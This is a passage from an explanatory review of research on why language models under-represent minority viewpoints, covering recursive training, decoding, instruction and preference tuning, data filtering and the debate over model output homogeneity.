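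Later researchers questioned whether developers would discard human text as completely as the simplest case assumes. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews this work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that adding each round's output to the earlier data, instead of replacing that data, avoids collapse. Kazdan and colleagues found in 2025 that quality declines slowly if each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Bertrand and colleagues found that training stays stable if enough of the data is real.

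In the sampling example, if 10% of each round's training text is newly collected human writing, a view found in 1% of human writing still makes up about 0.1% of the training text on average, even after it vanishes from the model's output. The view can therefore recover. An archive of old human text has the same effect only for the views it contains.

Other results are less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even when real data was mixed with synthetic data, and suggests that developers may need fresh real data in every round. Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some mean a runaway loss of quality, and others mean any lasting loss of variety. Avoiding a runaway loss of quality doesn't guarantee that a 1% view survives.

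Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that minorities would lose most. In their account, each generation of models favours dominant viewpoints more strongly and removes under-represented ones from the data, and communities with little text online have less real data to correct this. They report no test of viewpoints, and they accept that real systems may do better than small experiments and theoretical models suggest. Some evidence for unequal harm comes from earlier work, cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), in which feedback loops disproportionately reduced the representation of minority groups.

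### What larger models and more data repair

Larger models learn rarer material. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. Recall improved with both model size and the number of published works on the topic. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model recalled more obscure work. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, likewise found that most models trained on the same text performed similarly on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

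The gap between common and rare topics remains large even in very big models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that matching the higher score on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though this is far beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison is also harsher than a test of viewpoints would be, because a reference is either right or wrong, while a model can represent a minority position without remembering any particular text.

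More text from the minority also helps, and developers can partly make up for a shortage by repeating what they have. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a scarce source, such as German text, with plentiful English text in more than 2,000 training runs. The usual advice for repeating a whole training set is about four repetitions, but here the best number reached 15 to 20. Beyond that point, predictions on new German text got worse as the models memorised the examples. Larger models reached this point sooner, but their best predictions were still more accurate. Adding unique German text improved the best result at every model size.

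Repetition therefore helps a model learn from a small group's writing, but it can't supply views that the group's available texts leave out. A larger model also can't correct the proportions of views in its training text. If 5% of people hold view C but only 1% of the relevant texts express it, a larger model trained on more text of the same kind will come closer to 1%.

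## The view that the loss comes after pretraining

On this view, the base model has learned the minority answers, and later steps take them out of the output. Suppose a base model gives the three answers to the voting-age question their true shares of 70/25/5. Users may still never see answer C, because developers change the model's probabilities during tuning and then choose a decoding rule that changes them again.

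### Decoding

Decoding comes last, but its effect is the easiest to calculate. If the choice between A, B and C is a single draw, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the shares, which gives the 88/11/0.5 split after rescaling. The 90% cut-off, applied to the original shares, removes C and leaves 74/26/0.

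Lowering the temperature shrinks C's share gradually, and C still has 1.8% at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, A and B together hold 95%, so a cut-off of 95% or lower removes C completely, while any higher cut-off leaves its share unchanged. A cut-off of 97% therefore keeps C at that temperature. At 0.7, however, A and B together hold 98.2%, so the same cut-off removes C if the program applies the temperature first.

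A real system makes these adjustments at every token, so the result depends on where the views branch. Suppose every reply begins with "Keep" (70%) or "Change" (30%), and the replies that begin with "Change" divide between lowering the age and abolishing the limit. At this step B has a probability of 83% and C has 17%. B alone does not reach the 90% cut-off, so C can still be sampled. The last column of the table applies the same rules to the earlier case of ten equally common openings for A, with one each for B and C.

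| Decoding rule | Single choice | "Keep" or "Change" first | Ten openings for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random drawing | 70/25/5 | 70/25/5 | 70/25/5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88/11/0.5 | 84/15/0.6 | 43/55/2 |
| Top 90% | 74/26/0 | 70/25/5 | 74/26/0 |
| Greedy | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 0/100/0 |

With ten openings, a low temperature turns B into the majority answer, because it squares the probability of each opening separately.

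Decoding is not the only cause of the loss in many tuned models, because sampling at a temperature of 1 would not bring the minority views back. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on prompts for which every option should come up equally often. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and for some prompts the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14 nats, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would halve the gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to instruction-focused tuning. Picking an option at random is a different task from answering a contested question, but gaps of this size must come from the model's own probabilities.

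### One model answer per request

Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy as pretraining, so the penalty is still lowest when the model matches the shares in the data. But the web may contain thousands of answers to the voting-age question, while a tuning set typically pairs each request with one good answer. If that answer is A, the split in the data for this request is 100/0/0. The penalty starts at 0.357 nats for a model that gives A 70%, and it approaches zero only as A's probability approaches 1. The penalty never reaches zero, so every further pass over the example widens A's lead slightly.

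Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, for a model that learns to find paths through a network. When the model is fine-tuned on example paths, the best-fitting probability for each next step equals the frequency of that step in the examples, given the current position and the destination. If the examples contain only one continuation, its best-fitting probability is 100%. Their data contained ten paths for each pair of start and destination, so it could include several routes between them.

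The formula for cross-entropy loss suggests that the lost variety at this stage comes from the tuning data. If a hundred people drawn from the population had each answered the voting-age question in the tuning set, the same loss would teach the model something close to 70/25/5. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead repeats an explanation from earlier work that attributes the lost variety to the cross-entropy loss itself.

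The harm from training on one answer per question depends on how the model generalises. Suppose a tuning set contains many contested questions, each answered once by a randomly chosen person. A model that memorises the set puts all its probability on one answer to each question, and occasionally that answer is a minority one. A model that can't memorise the set has to predict answers from what the questions have in common, and it minimises its training penalty by spreading probability across the possible answers. Real tuning sets are less varied, because developers often give their writers a style guide or have another model write the answers. Similar questions then get similar answers, and the model learns the pattern much more firmly than it would from isolated examples.

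The single answer may also describe all three positions. Tuning on it still teaches the model one kind of reply, but that reply always includes C. Such a model would meet the Overton standard but fail the distributional one.

### What preference tuning aims for

The scores that guide preference tuning are called rewards, and the model that learns them from raters' choices is the reward model. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

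exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. Tuning then raises the average reward of the model's output, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before preference tuning. If refᵢ is the reference model's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the tuned model's, training maximises

J(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/refᵢ)

The second sum is the reverse KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence.

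To find the best q, define a target distribution

gᵢ = refᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives rᵢ = β log(gᵢ/refᵢ) + β log Z. When this replaces rᵢ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z − β Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/gᵢ)

The first term does not depend on q. The sum in the second is another reverse KL divergence, which is lowest when q equals g, so g is the optimum. It is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and recommends treating such training as matching a target distribution. If a model can't reproduce g exactly, its optimum is the closest distribution it can produce, as measured by reverse KL.

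The voting-age example needs rewards. Suppose the raters come from the same 70/25/5 population, and each prefers the reply that states his or her own view. When A meets B, holders of A choose A and holders of B choose B. If holders of C skip the pair, or split in the same proportion as everyone else, the odds are 70 to 25. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these odds into a reward difference of log 0.70 − log 0.25. The other pairs work the same way, so each answer's reward is the logarithm of its share, plus a constant that makes no difference. With p for the shares and a reference model that has learned them exactly,

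gᵢ is proportional to pᵢ × pᵢ^(1/β) = pᵢ^(1 + 1/β)

The majority's advantage counts twice, through the reference model and through the reward. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of β/(1 + β).

| β | Power | Split (A/B/C) | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 73/23/4 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 88/11/0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 96/4/0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 11 | over 99.99/0.001/almost 0 | 0.09 |

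At a β of 0.1, B would appear about once in 83,000 replies and C about once in four trillion. Decoding at a temperature of 0.5 would further sharpen the split already sharpened at a β of 1.

These figures assume that the reference model has learned the true shares, that the raters mirror the population and judge replies only by whether they agree with the view expressed, that each view has a single wording, and that training reaches the optimum. If the raters judge only the quality of the writing and all three answers are equally well written, the rewards are equal and the split stays at 70/25/5 at any β. If the raters' views differ from the population's, the raters' majority view gains share. With raters who split 30/60/10, the optimum is about 57/41/1 at a β of 1. At a β of 0.1, the model would answer B 99.7% of the time, although only a quarter of the population holds that view.

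Holders of C might not behave as assumed either. If they all prefer lowering the age to keeping it, A beats B by 70 to 30, which reduces A's advantage. The values of β also mean little without the scale of the rewards, because the formula depends only on r/β. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a much closer split, in which 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% the other. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the reply most raters prefer. The penalty prevents this but adds another distortion. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the tuned model's odds between two replies equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so the tuned model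 matches the raters only if the reference model was evenly split between the two.

Suppose raters prefer the second reply by 60 to 40, but the reference model gives the first reply 99% of the probability. The tuned model's odds are then 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, in favour of the reply that most raters like less. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so lopsided that the minority preference has almost no effect on the tuned model. They show that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family does not remove it. Their proof and the worked example both assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

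To test whether reference models are this lopsided in practice, the researchers generated two replies to each prompt with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probabilities for the two replies were very often close to 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They could not establish the cause but suspect differences in length. If the average token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make a reply about a million times less likely.

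If length is the cause, the finding has little bearing on viewpoints. A model may give one paragraph in favour of C a far lower probability than one short sentence in favour of A and still express C in 5% of its replies, because there are so many possible paragraphs in favour of C. The two replies in a pair may even express the same view. The other results for Llama-2-7B do not suggest a drastic narrowing either. Under standard preference tuning, the entropy of the model's output was 1.05 at a β of 1 and 0.92 at a β of 0.1.

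### A target with one peak

The argument of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, is that narrow output is often what the objective asks for. The odds between any two replies at the optimum follow from the formula for g:

log(g₁/g₂) = log(ref₁/ref₂) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Dividing by β turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model finds two replies equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the better reply becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. Even perfect training with unlimited data would produce this ratio, because it is the optimum.

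If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the odds are the same as in the reference model, even if β is reduced. The rarer reply can become as likely as the more common one only if its reward is higher. In the voting-age example, C's reward would have to exceed A's by β × log(70/5), or 2.64β.

GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that the loss occurs because the target distribution often has only one peak, not because reverse KL is mode-seeking. A flexible model can match its target under either direction of KL. Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target, but the odds between two replies with equal rewards remain the same as in the reference model.

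Whether this counts as a loss of minority views depends on the standard. The paper informally defines a distribution as multimodal if every high-reward reply has a high probability. A target of 70/25/5 with equal rewards does not meet that definition, because C's probability is low, but it meets the distributional standard exactly. The argument therefore implies a loss of minority views when rewards differ between views by more than a small fraction of β, or when the reference model has already neglected some of them.

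In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula for the optimum does not fully explain this result, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds and no run should have settled on 2.

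In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests from users, with a reward model judging the responses. Two standard training methods barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after it, depending on the method, and these differences were well within the margin of error. The narrowing that was nearly complete in the artificial two-answer task was hardly visible in this more natural one.

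### Narrowing when rewards are equal

The path that training takes may explain the runs that the optimum can't. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that raises the average reward without any pull to a reference model. Each step changes the score of answer i in proportion to

qᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

The factor qᵢ appears because the model learns only from answers it produces, so a common answer receives more updates. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gains faster, which makes it more common still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, even with equal rewards.

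The effect occurs only if some answers earn less reward than others. If every answer earned the same reward, the bracket would be zero and no score would change on average. Suppose half of a model's replies are badly written and earn 0, while the well-written half splits 70/25/5 between three views and earns 1 regardless of the view. Following the formula until only 1% of replies are bad changes the split among the good ones to about 94/5/0.8. (This calculation treats the bad replies as a single answer and gives every answer its own score.) Minority answers lose most of their share as the model learns to write well, even though the raters have no preference between the views.

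Wang, Shen and colleagues identify another way that variety can be lost. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and there is no pull, the training loss at each step equals the cross-entropy on the correct answers the model has just produced. Such training resembles repeated training on model output, where rare answers can drop out of a finite sample by chance. In their path-finding experiments, with a one-layer model and a network of 100 points, variety continued to fall after the model reached full accuracy on its training problems. Such chance losses could also explain why some of the runs with 1 and 2 settled on the number that the base model favoured less.

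Adding a pull towards the reference model changes the outcome of training. If the well-written replies earn equal rewards, the optimum preserves their original 70/25/5 split. Sinha and colleagues object that the pull only opposes the pressure towards common answers and needs careful adjustment. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that it preserved variety, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Dymetman notes that some developers of reasoning models have argued for dropping the pull. Their models would then lose this protection.

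The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks that have little to do with opinions. In the simplest test by Sinha and colleagues, a program moved around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. When trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the program concentrated on one region, even with an added bonus for varied behaviour.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

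Raters may favour majority answers without sharing the majority's opinions. Zhang and colleagues point to psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more truthful. They infer that raters prefer typical text, and they model the reward as

r = true usefulness + α log ref

Here the base model's probability measures how typical a reply is, and α is how strongly the raters prefer typical replies. With this reward, the optimal probabilities of equally useful replies are proportional to ref^(1 + α/β). When α is 1, the exponent is 1 + 1/β, the same as in the worked example, although the raters now have no opinion about the voting age.

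To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and at 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model. A reply's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

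The researchers also tested five base models on four other sets of preferences. The models assigned the preferred reply a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, against 50% by chance. One of the four sets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4, so its results are not direct evidence of human taste.

This kind of rater bias seems real, but its effect on output could be anything from negligible to overwhelming. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only about 0.003 for the whole reply. At a β of 0.1, the resulting power is 1.03, which would change a 70/25/5 split to about 71/25/5. Using 0.57 directly gives a power of 6.7 and a split of about 99.9/0.1/0. With an α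 of 0.003, the effect becomes large only at a very low β, such as 0.001, where the split would be about 98/2/0.004.

The estimate may also reflect more than a preference for familiar text. Text to which a base model assigns high probability may be clearer or more fluent, and matching the pairs on correctness does not rule this out. Typical wording also need not express a majority opinion. The sharpening applies to whole replies, so a minority view in standard wording could gain at the expense of a majority view that people express in many ways. The paper's remedy, prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities, recovers part of the lost variety, which suggests that a tuned model still retains many of the alternatives.

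### How far the pull to the reference model protects a view

Defenders of preference tuning can point out that the optimum never rules out an answer that the reference model considers possible. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* made an early version of this argument. It treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that tuning updates the original distribution instead of collapsing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states formally that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. This follows because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward.

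The guarantee is correct, but it sets no minimum above zero, so a view that appears once in four trillion replies satisfies it. Under the assumptions of the worked example, C would need a β of at least 3.3 to keep half its share, and at least about 1.5 to make up 1% of the output.

A minority view is much better protected when the rewards do not depend on the view, but the rewards then have to be almost exactly equal. C's odds against A halve for every 0.69β by which C's reward is below A's. That difference is 0.07 at a β of 0.1 and 0.0007 at a β of 0.001, and a reward model could easily produce the smaller one by mistake. A higher β allows larger differences, but it also limits every other change the developers want from tuning.

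The guarantee also concerns the optimum, which a real model may be unable to reach. Dymetman illustrates the danger with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and a reward of 1 for any valid one. As β approaches zero, the optimal distribution drops the invalid outputs and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest. Suppose a model can't reach this optimum, only two imperfect distributions. The first stays close to the optimal proportions and is valid 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on one output and is valid 98% of the time. With the probabilities in his example, the second distribution scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, because the extra validity then outweighs the loss of variety.

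Finally, the pull can only preserve what the reference model contains. Developers usually use the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, as the reference. If instruction tuning has already cut C from 5% to 0.1%, a strong pull during preference tuning will hold it near 0.1%.

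## The view that models mirror a skewed record and that the loss is overstated

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the proportions of views in its training text, but these may differ from the proportions among people. Some researchers attribute much of the loss to this difference, which exists before training begins. Others question how large the loss is, because a prominent study of how similar model outputs are did not compare the models with people.

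### Who writes the training text

The legal essay *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that web text is overwhelmingly English and Western, and written by people with the education and access to publish online. It argues that a model trained on this text treats those writers' assumptions as the default, so minority ways of thinking are present in the training text but subordinate in the output. Abiri and Towfigh say later tuning changes a model's output without changing what it has learned, so they want regulators to look at how developers build models, including the make-up of the training data. A survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), adds that an active minority of users writes most of the web's content, and that people from Western, educated and rich populations are over-represented among them.

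How much of the training text expresses a view depends on the share of people who hold it (p), the average number of texts each holder writes (w), and the fraction of those texts that remains after filtering (s).

share of the textᵢ = pᵢwᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼsⱼ

Suppose that, in the voting-age example, holders of A write three times as many texts per person as holders of B, while holders of C write half as many as holders of B. The population's 70/25/5 split then becomes 88/11/1 in the unfiltered text. If filters keep 90% of the texts for A and B but half of those for C, the split becomes 89/11/0.6. A model that learns this filtered text perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1 gives almost the same output as a model that has learned the population's true shares and samples at 0.5, so researchers who look only at the output can't tell the two models apart.

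Differences in how much people write can also inflate a minority view's share of the text. If each holder of C wrote ten times as many texts as each other person, C would make up 34% of the unfiltered text.

### What filters remove

Developers usually start from a web crawl and filter out much of it based on language, quality and offensiveness. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. The collection focuses on English, so its developers used a classifier to remove text in other languages. A model trained on such a collection learns the views of people who write in other languages mainly from English text about them.

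Quality filters are selective in a less obvious way. Many learn to recognise good text from reference collections such as Wikipedia. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar web collection tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how often African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, appears in 12 open training collections. Their classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.007% in the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. These figures are probably too high. When native speakers checked a sample of the texts that the classifier had picked out from C4, a widely used web collection,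 they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

C4 exists in two versions, with and without a block list that removes any page containing certain words. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had labelled as African American Language. They also tested 16 automated filters, 13 of which were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a filter that favours wealthy areas does not necessarily disfavour every dialect.

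Dialect is an imperfect proxy for opinion because people can express the same view in either variety of English. These filters change the mix of views only to the extent that the people whose writing they remove hold different views from everyone else.

Block lists can also remove text because of whom it mentions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied C4's list of sexual vocabulary and three other filters to sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. The filters disagreed most about sentences mentioning Central Americans, of which the C4 list flagged 99.3% and two trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

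These rates cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about transgender people the filters remove. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the annotators might have removed more of a random sample.

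Developers may not need to filter so heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. The unfiltered pool gave better results than all five when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. The pool was thousands of times smaller than the training text of a model such as Olmo 3, and the experiment did not measure viewpoints. Unfiltered text would still come mostly from the people who write most.

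Newer filters, meant to remove machine-generated material, may add a further skew. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that such material made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. They warn that the detectors developers use to remove it may discard authentic but uncommon language, such as reclaimed slurs, while leaving generated text in place.

### When outsiders write about a group

The record may also be wrong about who holds which view. Web text rarely identifies its writer, and Wang and colleagues argue that when a text names a group, the writer is often an outsider. They suggest that this affects some groups more than others. White people rarely mention their own race, so others write much of the text that mentions it. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

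In the earlier example, 60% of the small group's members hold view C, that the voting age should be abolished. Suppose members write a fifth of the texts that mention the group's opinion, and outsiders write the rest and attribute C to only 10% of the group. C's share of these texts is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. A model that matches that share exactly will express C in 20% of its replies when asked to speak for the group. The misportrayal that Wang and colleagues measured fits this explanation, though their experiment did not trace the answers to training text.

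Native speakers who read the C4 sample judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. About 70% of those did not seem to be written by humans. The rest, about 15% of all the texts with these features, seemed to come from human outsiders, including companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had assigned to the dialect overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are an authentic part of Black culture but a poor sample of how people ordinarily speak. A count of documents therefore overstates how much of a group's everyday language the collection contains.

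### The case that models form a hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 with a 90% cut-off. The main results cover 25 of these models.

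The researchers compared the answers with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They treated each list as a vector and measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. As a baseline, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

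In the paper's leading example, models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from 25 models in two dimensions and reported "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The study won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In its announcement, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) said that ten people might write ten unique metaphors, but the study did not collect any metaphors from people.

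Few of the requests concern disputed opinions. The researchers drew their 100 requests from a collection of 26,000, in which 2.3% were value-laden questions and 2.5% were controversial ones. The results therefore mainly concern creative and practical writing, and they apply to minority viewpoints only by analogy.

### How much of the evidence survives

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any writer's answers to the same request would be more similar than the random baseline. That baseline compares answers to unrelated requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them. A more demanding baseline is the similarity between two answers that respond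 to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

Schaeffer and colleagues took the answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings. Because the similarity scores are computed from the same embeddings, they also had a language model read answers to 15 of the requests and label the core idea of each one.

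| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different embedding groups | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a decoding rule intended to increase variety, and their ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so a score above it does not show that two answers share an idea. But same-request pairs overall pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, depending on how the ideas are separated. Some of the repetition is therefore real, though much less than the random baseline suggests.

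The stricter baseline also has a weakness. It consists of model answers, which may share a style that makes even different ideas look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.111 to one another and 0.109 to other models' answers. Style alone therefore adds almost no similarity when the topics differ, but it might add more when the topic is the same.

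Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 of the 25 models if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Nobody has calculated what number to expect from varied writers answering the same question.

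The two-cluster description has the weakest support. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original researchers' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The supposed second cluster was largely a product of plotting the embeddings in two dimensions, which captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in the new data, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

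This correction gives limited reassurance about minority answers, because one dominant answer with a long tail can be more lopsided than two clusters. The tail is also thinner than it first appears, since 26 of the 37 comparisons that the labels identified appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and rewording the request raised the measured variety.

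In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used a simpler measure that doesn't need embeddings. The study asked 105 models for single words in 96 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree". On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of replies. Parikh used this to test a crude version of the idea that models mirror their training text. If models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in text, the most common answer would have averaged 12%. When asked to name a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in 4 of 828 replies, although "potato" is the more frequent word in text.

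The test rules out the possibility that the model copies overall word frequencies, but a language model learns how often a word follows a particular context. Writers who need an example of a vegetable may choose carrots most of the time. To test that, researchers would have to count the vegetables named in comparable contexts in the training text.

### Why a human baseline decides the question

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does the same may be reflecting that habit. Whether it has lost any variety depends on how often people choose the river and how often the river appears in comparable training text. The same model output can have three explanations depending on these two rates, as invented figures illustrate.

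| People who choose a river | Training text | Model output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The model reflects people faithfully |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | The model copies a skewed record |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | Training, tuning or decoding has flattened the output |

Comparing model output with a sample of human answers shows whether there is a loss to explain. If people choose the river only 40% of the time, researchers also need to check the training text to tell whether it was already skewed or the model flattened it.

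Similarity scores need a human baseline for the same reason. Suppose that every pair of answers with the same idea scores above 0.8, and that 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas do too. For 61% of all pairs to pass, between 43 and 52% of them must share an idea. This is only a rough estimate because the percentages come from different sets of answers, and the true share would be higher if some same-idea pairs score below 0.8. A similar amount of repetition can occur without any loss of viewpoints. Two people drawn at random from the voting-age population agree with probability 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 56%, and so would two answers from a model that reproduced the 70/25/5 split perfectly. For a request to which people give ten equally common answers, the human figure would be 10%, and a model at 50% would have lost a great deal of that variety.

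Fifty answers from one model go to fifty users, so they should be compared with the answers of fifty people responding once each, not one person responding fifty times. The wording of the question must also match. When Parikh asked models for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond", but the share rose to 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone". In the categories where published human answers exist, Parikh found that the top answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of people's first responses, which suggests a real loss on these simple questions.

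New human samples are becoming hard to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use the answers as a baseline.

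## Whether the narrowing is present before tuning

Tuning may remove minority views that a base model still expresses, or it may only bring out a preference that the base model already had. Two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite answers, although their measurements are mostly compatible.

### Base models against tuned models

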